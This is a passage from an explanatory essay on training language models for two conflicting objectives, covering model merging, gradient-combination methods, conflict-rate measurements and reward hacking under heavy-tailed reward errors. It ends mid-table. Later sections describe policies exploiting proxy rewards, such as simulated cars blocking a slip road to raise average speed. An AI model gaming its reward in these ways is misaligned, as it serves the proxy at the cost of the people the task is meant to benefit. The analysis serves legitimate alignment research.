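Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the welfare and prosperity models, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this way of merging models trained on different rewards and called the result a rewarded soup. A user can change the balance between the two goals by changing λ, without training another model.

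However, halfway between two good sets of parameters isn't always the best compromise. Xie and colleagues give an example of a model with only two parameters, x and y, and two objectives:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first objective is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so merging the two models equally gives (2, 0). But if both objectives have equal weight, the best parameters are (2, −0.6). The same error in y lowers the second objective's score four times as much as the first's, so the best y is closer to the second objective's optimum. The average score is −3.5 for the merged model and −2.6 for the best one. Xie and colleagues suggest first training each model on a mixture of both objectives, with 60% of the weight on its main objective. Merging those two models gives about (2, −0.58), which is much closer to the best parameters.

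In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured the gap on a real language model. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then merged neighbouring versions to approximate models trained at the weights in between. They compared each merged model with a model trained directly at that intermediate weight and with the existing version whose weight was nearest.

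| Method | Average gap in helpfulness score | Average gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Using the nearest version | 1.06 | 2.32 |

Merging came closer overall, and in five of ten comparisons Tsoi and Dönmez couldn't detect a difference between the merged model and the directly trained one. But merging fell well short on helpfulness when nearly all the weight was on helpfulness. They trained each model only once and tested merges only at the midpoint, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The test was also fairly easy, because the models in each pair had similar weights. A rewarded soup merges models trained for one objective each, which are likely to differ more.

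### Models that take the weights as an input

A developer can instead train one model to respond to different weights on its objectives. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google did this in *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024) by drawing new weights at every training step and rewarding the model according to them. The weights also control how the model blends several sets of parameters, much as in a rewarded soup. Unlike a rewarded soup, the model is trained on many blends, so it can learn parameters that still work well when averaged.

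They tested the method on writing summaries, with one reward that favoured concise summaries and two that favoured detailed ones. The new model did better than rewarded soups at intermediate weights but worse when all the weight was on one reward, as expected, because rewarded soups then uses a model trained for that reward alone. Most of these experiments used a model with only 220 million parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for current models.

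Wang and colleagues also proved that combining the predictions of separately trained models can be close to optimal when the best behaviour for each reward is similar, and gave an example where it fails because the best behaviours differ. The method is therefore less dependable when welfare and prosperity conflict, which is when the developer needs it most.

Liang and colleagues also combine predictions, with one set for each objective. Suppose the welfare predictions give each of the three policies a strength proportional to its welfare score, and the prosperity predictions do the same for prosperity. Averaging the two gives A and C a strength of 5 and B a strength of 4, the same as the weighted sum. But their method also learns to recognise answers that fail on any objective and makes those answers less likely. If this penalty is large enough, B could win.

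This method had the best overall science scores for all three models tested. Its lead over the next best method was large on one model (62.7 against 45.0) and small on another (69.3 against 68.7). It also did slightly better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In a tool-use test, moving weight towards one objective improved performance on that objective without any retraining.

Wang and colleagues' model has no such penalty. It learns to maximise whichever weighted sum the user asks for. If the user gradually shifted weight from prosperity to welfare, the best recommendation would change from C to A and would never be B.

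### Who sets the trade-off?

With a weighted sum, the developer sets the trade-off by choosing the weights and the units. Doubling every prosperity score has the same effect as doubling the weight on prosperity, so whoever designs the scoring scale also influences the trade-off. A threshold is easier to explain to people outside the project, because the developer only has to defend a statement such as "no policy may score below 3 for welfare".

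With pooled labels, the trade-off between welfare and prosperity depends on the mix of raters and which answers they compare. A company could hire more raters with a business background and shift its model towards prosperity without anyone deciding to. With GDPO, the trade-off depends partly on chance, because how much a point of welfare counts depends on what other answers the model happened to write.

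Merged models and models that take the objectives' weights as an input let someone choose the balance after training. Wang and colleagues suggest showing users a range of answers and letting them pick their favourite. Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected decide which trade-offs to offer, and they warn that a user could shift the weight towards helpfulness to get less safe answers.

That distinction between users and the people affected matters for welfare and prosperity. If the owner of a polluting plant uses the model, the owner can put all the weight on prosperity, and the people living downwind have no say in the weighting.

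## Can one tell before training whether two objectives will conflict?

A developer can train one model on two objectives without thresholds or an adjustable balance if they rarely conflict, but somebody has to choose a trade-off if they often do. A quick way to tell which case applies before training would save a lot of work. Researchers have looked for one mainly by studying qualities of chatbot answers, such as helpfulness, correctness and brevity.

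### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The most studied pair of objectives is helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used human judgements of both to train an assistant, and later papers cite their work as evidence that such values conflict. The two conflict, for example, when someone asks how to make a bomb, because clear instructions would help that person but endanger everyone else.

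Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, for one of these goals or for both. Reward models then scored the answers, with higher scores being better:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
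| Both goals | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training for both goals improved both, even though training for only one ruined performance on the other. The starting model was well below the Pareto front, so it could improve on both goals before gains on one required losses on the other.

The trade-off is clearer among models already trained on both goals. Across the six models that Tsoi and Dönmez used in their merging test, each increase in the weight on helpfulness made the answers more helpful on average and more harmful.

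How much two objectives conflict also depends on the question. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model that reads the desired weights in its prompt, then asked it which animals to hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences, local laws and safety. That advice is useful to a hunter and makes the answer safer, so the two goals partly support each other here. A safe answer to the question about the bomb is much less useful to the person asking.

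### Two measurements

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measurements that a developer can make before training on both objectives. One is the conflict rate, which is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, where the two goals favour different answers. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers to policy questions, once for welfare and once for prosperity. Two pairs tie for prosperity, so they are excluded. In six of the remaining eight, the same answer is better for both goals. The goals conflict in the other two, so the conflict rate is 2/8, or 25%.

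This rate limits how well any model can rank those answers. When the goals favour different answers, a model that ranks the pair correctly for one goal gets it wrong for the other. With a conflict rate of k, its accuracy averaged over the two goals can't exceed 1 − k/2, which is 87.5% in this example. However, a model that writes its own answers could suggest a third that is better for both goals, such as the polluting plant with a filter.

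The other measurement is a score correlation. A reference model, which has learned to imitate good answers but hasn't yet been trained on either objective's preferences, writes one answer to each of several hundred questions. A reward model then scores every answer for both objectives. The correlation is high if answers that score well for one objective also tend to score well for the other.

The two measurements can disagree completely. Suppose there are three questions with two possible answers each, and the scores for welfare and prosperity are:

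| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (8, 7) | (7, 8) |

Each question has a different best answer for each goal, so the conflict rate is 100%. But if the reference model gives the first answer each time, its scores are (2, 1), (5, 4) and (8, 7), and their correlation is 1. The correlation is high only because some questions get better answers than others. Like the correlation across countries, it doesn't show whether the same option is best for both goals in any single choice.

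### Seven pairs of objectives

Tsoi and Dönmez compared these measurements with training results for seven pairs of objectives, each of which included helpfulness. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset that human raters scored, and three from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

They trained on pairs of answers in which one was more helpful, and a reward model for the second objective adjusted how strongly the model had to prefer the helpful answer. If the second objective also favoured that answer, the required preference grew. If it favoured the other answer, the requirement shrank or even reversed. Tsoi and Dönmez trained a separate model at each of five or six weights, then checked whether it beat the reference model on both objectives. They trained for verbosity in both directions, so there are eight rows:

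| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 23% | One of six |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18% | None |
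| Following instructions (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The HelpSteer results are roughly what the measurements predict. An answer usually has to be correct to be helpful, so training for either quality tends to improve the other. Helpfulness and conciseness did conflict. The model became more concise and less helpful when helpfulness had little weight, and the reverse happened when it had a lot. At a weight of 0.4, both averages improved, but helpfulness rose only from 0.621 to 0.628, and Tsoi and Dönmez don't count this as a joint improvement.

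The conflict rate distinguished complexity from shorter answers better than correlation did. Judged by correlation, shorter answers looked slightly more compatible with helpfulness than complexity did. But the more helpful answer was the longer one in 77% of comparisons, and helpfulness and brevity never clearly improved together.

### Why the measurements failed on UltraFeedback

The UltraFeedback pairs have high correlations, but no weight improved both objectives in any pair. Their conflict rates are less encouraging, closer to the rate for complexity than for correctness. Still, a trade-off should usually let one objective gain at the other's expense. When helpfulness was paired with honesty or with following instructions, average helpfulness fell at every weight too.

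The trained models had learned to ramble. Some averaged more than 900 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model, and repeated themselves in nearly every answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models answer again with settings that discourage repetition, the UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed.

In these new averages, helpfulness and honesty both scored above the reference model at every weight, and so did the pair of helpfulness and instruction following. Honesty rose only slightly, from 0.535 to about 0.55, and truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to 0.574 at best. Tsoi and Dönmez don't conclude that the objectives are compatible, because the same reward model scored both sets of answers and might simply give repetitive answers lower scores. Settling the question would require a different evaluator.

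The amount of training data also mattered. When Tsoi and Dönmez dropped long examples and kept only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs, the correlation and conflict rate for correctness hardly changed (0.98 and 2%). But helpfulness and correctness now improved together only at the three lowest weights on helpfulness. At the three highest, both averages fell below the reference model's. So even an almost perfectly compatible pair of objectives can fail for reasons other than conflict.

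Tsoi and Dönmez used small, old models (LLaMA-2-7B and Alpaca-7B) and trained each version only once. The measurements seem useful for choosing which pairs of objectives to examine more closely, but eight settings are too few to establish a cutoff, such as a conflict rate below which joint training is safe.

### Training the second objective only on agreement

Tsoi and Dönmez also split the data by whether the two objectives agreed. They kept the helpfulness comparisons the same and trained the reward model for the second objective on either the agreeing pairs or the conflicting pairs. This is close to the original proposal, in which a developer deliberately leaves out conflicts.

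For shorter answers, the agreeing pairs were those in which the shorter answer was also more helpful. Models trained with the reward model from these pairs improved their helpfulness score from 0.62 to between 0.69 and 0.70 at all four weights tested. Their concision scores barely changed at the lowest weight on helpfulness and got worse at the higher ones, although their answers had fewer words on average than the reference model's. With the conflicting pairs, the models became clearly more concise but less helpful at low weights on helpfulness.

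So an objective learned only from agreement cases mostly served the other objective. But the two sets of pairs differed in size and content as well as in agreement, and Tsoi and Dönmez describe the results as suggestive, not causal.

The effect of conflict is also hard to isolate when the pairs are split the same way for instruction-following. Models trained on the conflicting pairs showed something close to a trade-off, with slightly better instruction-following and slightly lower helpfulness at low weights. But at the lowest weight they also wrote much shorter answers than models trained on the agreeing pairs (an average of 212 words against 676), so length could again explain part of the difference.

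### When one objective improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study interference between objectives during training. They define an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than random noise and by more than 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves after that peak.

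In their main experiment, they rewarded small models for solving mathematics problems correctly, showing clear steps and being concise. They tried nine existing ways of combining the rewards and one of their own on each of three models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that suffered in all 19.

Accuracy might have fallen because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang also trained one of the models on accuracy alone. Its accuracy finished at 53.5%, about 6 percentage points below its peak. With equal weights on all three objectives, it finished at 35.9%, about 14 points below its peak. Most of the larger drop therefore came from training on the objectives together.

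The conciseness reward was unusually hard to earn because an answer had to be shorter than the average of all the model's training answers so far, and that average fell as answers shrank. A model trained only for conciseness ended up writing about two tokens per answer. A prosperity objective could likewise have a target that keeps rising if it rewarded growth over previous results instead of a level of income.

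Eighteen of the 19 cases involved the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same data, rewards and training procedure, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. The larger models differed in the same way, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy on one set of problems fell from a peak of 67% to 51% with Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31% to 80% with Qwen3-8B. Two developers could therefore measure the same conflict rate in the same data and get opposite results from training.

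### Why interference happens

Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a covariance, which measures whether two scores tend to be high in the same answers. Training on a combined score raises welfare if the high-scoring answers also tend to be better for welfare, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. For a weighted sum with a share w on welfare, one small training step on a single question changes average welfare by approximately:

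η × [w × Var(W) + (1 − w) × Cov(W, P)]

Here η is the size of the step, and W and P are the welfare and prosperity scores of the answers the model might write. Var(W) is the variance of the welfare scores, and Cov(W, P) is the covariance between the welfare and prosperity scores. If the covariance is positive, the step raises both scores whatever the weights, but if it is negative, whether both rise depends on the weights.

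If the model is equally likely to recommend each of the three policies from the previous section, which scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the variance of each score is about 16.9 and the covariance is about −16.4. Both averages rise only if welfare has between 49.3% and 50.7% of the weight. Above that range, welfare improves at prosperity's expense, and below it, the reverse happens.

Even a mild conflict can keep one score from rising if the other varies much more. If welfare and prosperity have a correlation of only −0.2 across the model's answers, but prosperity scores have ten times the standard deviation, welfare needs more than two thirds of the weight to rise at all. A developer could mistake this for a deep conflict between the goals when much of the problem comes from how the scores are scaled.

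Over a training run, the effect depends on the average across questions. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, models had to follow instructions such as a required format, write helpful answers and be concise. Helpfulness was measured only by word count, capped at 150 words, so it directly opposed conciseness. The combined score worked against helpfulness on about 42% of training prompts. Helpfulness ended slightly below its starting point, while instruction-following improved.

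The covariance doesn't explain everything. In the mathematics experiment, it was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, but accuracy still fell from its peak. The formula describes one small training step, and the model's likely answers change as it trains. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also get stuck in solutions that favour the easier objectives, especially if the model initially gives the best answer a low probability. They consider this mainly an explanatory framework, since the relevant quantities would take too much computing power to calculate for modern models.

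### Gradients that don't conflict

Researchers often look for conflict between two objectives by comparing their gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in a model's parameters that improves the objective fastest. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a small step that improves one objective will harm the other.

In Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments, interference occurred even though the gradients seldom opposed each other. Most were somewhat aligned or nearly at right angles, and they moved closer to right angles as training continued. When two gradients are at right angles, a very small step for conciseness has no immediate effect on accuracy, but it doesn't protect accuracy either. Real training takes thousands of larger, imprecise steps, and a weak push towards accuracy is easily lost among them. A developer who finds no opposing gradients at the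 start of training therefore has little assurance that the objectives won't interfere later.

When gradients do conflict, some methods adjust the step so that both objectives can improve. Suppose a model has only two parameters. The welfare gradient is (2, 0) and the prosperity gradient is (−1, 1), and welfare gets 60% of the weight. The methods then choose these steps:

| Method | Step | Change in welfare | Change in prosperity |
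|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.80, 0.40) | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.60) | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| RACO | (0.55, 0.65) | +1.09 | +0.11 |

The changes are the immediate effects per unit of step size. The weighted sum improves welfare but harms prosperity, even though another step would improve both. MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) finds the shortest vector it can make by averaging the two gradients. A step along this vector improves both objectives at the same rate. However, MGDA ignores the 60% weight, and it can slow progress on an objective that still needs a lot of improvement because the other is nearly finished.

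GAPO, the method Li, Zhang and colleagues used on Mistral-7B, first rescales the gradients. The version in the table gives them equal length, so the objective with the longer original gradient improves more. The basic method still does not use the developer's weights, though a variant does. On the dataset in the first table, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA.

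RACO (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*) starts from the weighted sum and adds a limited correction towards the objective that would otherwise suffer. The table uses a correction of 0.4, which Chen and colleagues chose for several models. This correction turns the loss of prosperity into a small gain and keeps about two thirds of the gain in welfare. RACO also prevents the correction from giving an objective more weight than the developer assigned to it.

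Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, judging quality by human preference and conciseness by length. The two objectives favoured different summaries in 60% of the pairs. The earlier formula implies that no model could rank more than 70% of all pairs correctly, averaged across both objectives. The other 40% of pairs still leave room to improve on both. With 80% of the weight on quality, RACO improved a Llama model on both objectives, while two competing methods improved only quality.

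RACO also usually gave better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-5.1, with priority given to harmlessness, its answers won between 43% and 79% of the time, depending on the model, the weights and the competing method.

These methods don't reliably prevent interference. MGDA did well on Mistral-7B, but it produced the largest loss in one of Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments, where accuracy fell 42 points from its peak. Its guarantee of improving every objective requires a very small step and exact gradients, and real training has neither. Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, monitors the covariance and raises an objective's weight when it gets too low. In their best setting for a small model, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points, but made the responses somewhat less concise. When a summarisation model collapsed to writing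 about four tokens per summary, COVER couldn't reverse the collapse.

Developers who want a single model to handle many different weights on its objectives also don't know in advance which weights will be difficult. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on nearly equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness. Their method keeps shifting training towards the weights the model currently handles worst.

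### Measuring welfare and prosperity

A developer could measure the conflict rate for welfare and prosperity fairly easily. This mainly requires a sample of questions that users actually ask, on topics from national tax policy to a hospital's choice of ventilator. The developer would have to measure the rate before removing the conflicts, because a dataset that contains only agreement cases has a conflict rate of zero by design.

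The choice of answers matters as much as the choice of questions. In the earlier example with three policies, welfare and prosperity disagree about all three possible pairs. If the developer adds two policies that are worse than all of these on both goals, and one of the two is worse than the other on both, there are ten pairs and only three conflicts. The rate falls from 100% to 30%, although choosing among the original three policies is just as difficult. The developer would do better to use several plausible answers from the model they plan to train.

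As with separate reward models, each rater should judge only one goal, using a fixed definition of welfare. Someone judging both might pick the better answer overall and mark it as the winner on both goals, which would hide conflicts. Labeling mistakes can make conflicts look more common than they are. If the true conflict rate is 5% and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the measured rate will be about 21%. Having several people rate some of the same pairs would help the developer estimate how much of the apparent conflict is error.

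The conflict rate weights all conflicts equally, so a choice between two bus routes that differ slightly in noise and cost counts as much as a decision on whether to allow a plant that would poison a town. A rate of 3% could be harmless or unacceptable, depending on which decisions are in the 3%. The raters should therefore also record how much the wrong choice would harm each goal.

To measure the correlation, the developer should have the model write several answers to each question, score each answer on both goals, and compare the scores within each question. This avoids the error in the three-question example, where differences between questions hid a conflict in every choice. The developer can also use these scores in the covariance formula to estimate whether a proposed weighting would initially raise both scores.

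The scorer also has to detect the relevant harm. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, a classifier for toxic language measured harmlessness. Its score stayed at 0.999 while the word-count measure of helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72. The goals appear compatible, but the classifier could also have given a high score to politely worded instructions for making a bomb. Similarly, a welfare scorer that counted only consumption would show little conflict with prosperity, because it would miss most of the ways welfare and prosperity differ.

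If the conflict rate were low, the conflicts minor and the within-question correlation high, joint training would be a reasonable bet. But one couldn't tell from these numbers which goal the model would follow in the remaining conflicts, because the cases where the goals agree don't determine that. Small training runs at several weightings of the two goals would be more informative than any measurement of the data, if they lasted long enough. When Lu and Jiang trained a small model on all three mathematics objectives, accuracy peaked within about the first 40 of 315 steps and then declined, which a trial that stopped at 40 steps would have missed.

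## Does the agreement last when the model optimises harder?

Training searches for high-scoring answers, and a longer search finds answers with higher scores. Even if ordinary answers that serve one goal also serve the other, the unusual answers found this way may not. How quickly the goals diverge depends on the correlation between them, the errors in their scores and whatever the scores leave out.

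### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest search is to have the model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the scorer measures only prosperity. Put welfare (W) and prosperity (P) on scales where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the answers, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then:

W = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z

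Here Z is the part of welfare unrelated to prosperity. Choosing by prosperity gives a high P but leaves Z at its average of zero. If m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen answer has expected prosperity m and expected welfare rm. Choosing by welfare would give expected welfare m, so the shortfall is (1 − r)m.

Now suppose the scorer adds the two goals with equal weights. The sum has a variance of 2 + 2r and a covariance with welfare of 1 + r, so its correlation with welfare is (1 + r)/√(2 + 2r), which simplifies to √((1 + r)/2). By the same reasoning, the chosen answer has an expected welfare of √((1 + r)/2) × m, and the same expected prosperity. With r = 0.9, that is about 97% of the maximum for each goal:

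| Number of answers | Expected welfare, choosing by welfare | Choosing by prosperity | Choosing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 4.74 |

Choosing the best of ten answers by prosperity gives 0.15 standard deviations less welfare than choosing by welfare, and the gap grows to 0.32 with a thousand answers. Choosing by the sum of the two scores reduces these gaps to 0.04 and 0.08. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, choosing by the sum still gets 87% of the maximum for each goal, while choosing by prosperity gets only 50% of the maximum for welfare. This is the strongest quantitative argument for combining the goals, provided that the developer can measure both well.

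Harder search never harms welfare in this model. Even when the scorer ignores welfare, the chosen answer is better for welfare as n grows, though it falls further behind the best available. However, the same answer is less likely to be best for both goals as n grows. With r = 0.9, the probability is 86% when n = 2 and falls towards zero.

The correlation has to hold among the answers to a single question, and the figures for countries can't show whether it does. The calculation also assumes that the scores are free of error and that the relationship stays the same at the extremes.

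### Errors with heavy tails

A real scorer gives each answer a reward equal to its true value plus an error, so a search for high rewards finds answers with large errors as well as good answers. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

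Suppose welfare is normally distributed, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among ten answers, the largest error is typically 3 or 4 and the highest welfare about 1.5, so welfare still has some influence on the choice. Among a million answers, the largest error is roughly 1,000 and the highest welfare about 4.9, so the chosen answer will almost certainly have an enormous error and probably only ordinary welfare.

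*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of answers above a reward threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the average true value of those answers keeps rising for as long as better answers exist.

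Developers usually try to limit the damage from errors by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, and P(x) is the trained model's. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers has an error of 1,000. A trained model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward for a divergence of only 0.08. If one answer in ten billion has an error of 100,000, giving such answers 0.01% of the time adds the same 10 points for a divergence of about 0.001. The larger the error, the less the model has to change to exploit it. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers with an error of 1,000 even 1% of the time would require a divergence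 of about 5,000.

A small divergence from the starting model doesn't guarantee much when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence, but have no more true value than the starting model. They add that other policies also earn high rewards, and that training may well find those instead.

Adding a welfare score to a prosperity score with heavy-tailed errors doesn't fix the problem, because the sum has a heavy tail too. Taking the lower of the two scores would help, since an absurdly high prosperity score couldn't lift the result above a modest welfare score. A developer could also cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Capping the prosperity score could likewise give a financial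 crash the same score as a mild recession.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that one reward model scored highly. A language model that gave the best text they found in 1% of its responses would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of about 13.

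Light-tailed errors aren't enough to preserve the agreement if the errors depend on how good the answer is. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a scorer rates very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of average. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers that score above 6, middling ones with a large positive error are more than a million times as common as exceptional ones. A search over policies could similarly select an untested scheme with a wild forecast over a well-studied scheme that works.

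Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued in earlier experiments with small reward models.

### What the score leaves out

An error-free score can still fail if it covers only some of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimises such a score with limited resources, so improving one thing eventually means giving up another.

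Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the score. With an invented starting point that fits this limit, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, the system could develop like this:

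| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the overall value peaks midway and ends below its starting point. A developer who stopped checking midway would have seen both rise together, and could wrongly conclude that the score would remain a good guide to overall value.

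Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed, incomplete score can eventually push overall value below any level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has sufficiently diminishing returns. Second, something the score omits must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

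Adding goals to the score does help. Overall value would end at 10 if the score included only revenue, 14.1 if it included two attributes, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. By this reasoning, a model trained on both welfare and prosperity should do better than one trained on prosperity alone. But if the welfare score counts health and consumption and omits friendship, a hard enough search will still sacrifice friendship for small gains in the other two.

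One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the score omits, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of what it omits. Another is to revise the score as conditions change. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are scarce, so a score that includes only those two is a good choice. Midway, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and the designers should stop or switch scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular revisions can guarantee improvement until the attributes that matter most are equally worth improving. The guarantee requires that the machine waste no resources and that it change the world slowly compared with how often people revise the score. A developer who finetunes a model once and then leaves it in use for years doesn't meet the second condition.

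### Can two goals be impossible to pull apart?

A developer might hope to define welfare and prosperity so that no amount of optimisation could raise one while lowering the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. A policy is a rule that sets how likely the model is to take each action in each situation. The paper calls two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward while lowering the second.

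A proof shows that two rewards can avoid being hackable across all policies only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value, and so provides no guidance.

This is because a model can act at random. Suppose, with invented scores for welfare and prosperity, that a hospital scores (10, 10), a road scores (6, 4) and doing nothing scores (0, 0). Both goals rank the three options in the same order. But a model that recommends the hospital half the time and nothing the other half averages (5, 5), which is worse than the road for welfare and better for prosperity. To prevent this disagreement, the road would have to be the same fraction of the way from nothing to the hospital on both scales, as it would be at (6, 6). The same must hold for every other policy, and then the two goals rank all policies identically.

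The theorem still applies if we combine the goals. If the model recommends the hospital 55% of the time and nothing the rest of the time, it averages 5.5 on both welfare and prosperity. Switching from the road to this policy raises the sum from 10 to 11 but lowers welfare from 6 to 5.5.

Limiting the model to policies that are nearly optimal, or to ones that hardly ever act at random, doesn't change the result. The result can have exceptions when the model has only a finite list of policies. If it had to choose outright between the hospital, the road and neither, the two goals would never conflict. But a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and training can adjust them by tiny amounts, so its policies don't form a short list.

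The theorem therefore applies to nearly every pair of goals people would want to combine, but it gives little indication of how much harm to expect. Under its definition, a trivial disagreement over two strange policies counts as much as a disaster. In the earlier calculation, welfare and prosperity are hackable with a correlation of 0.9, yet choosing by prosperity still gets 90% of the possible gain in welfare. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

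### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser definition of reward hacking, based on a reference policy such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true objective in the situations the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

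Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true objective improves:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r is the correlation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, giving especially heavy weight to behaviour that was rare under the reference.

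With the formula, the first calculation no longer needs all of its assumption of normality. When a developer keeps the best of n answers from the reference model, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. Suppose prosperity is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with welfare, but the relationship between them can have any shape. Choosing the most prosperous of ten answers then raises expected welfare by at least 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 1.38 if the two are jointly normal. With 60 answers, the correlation alone no longer rules out a result worse than the reference model's average.

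Combining the goals makes the guarantee last longer. The equal-weight sum has a correlation of about 0.975 with welfare. If the sum is normally distributed, the guaranteed improvement is still positive with 300 answers but not with 400, so the search can be about six times as large as with one goal alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with the square root of χ². They tested this and other penalties in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars influenced traffic on a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. The cars learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway moving while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. In another, a policy chose restrictions during a pandemic, and the proxy left out their political downsides.

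The simulation most like welfare and prosperity gave insulin to patients with diabetes. The true objective was their health, and the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. The researchers also trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true objective. This table shows the true reward, where higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
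|---|---|---|---|---|---|
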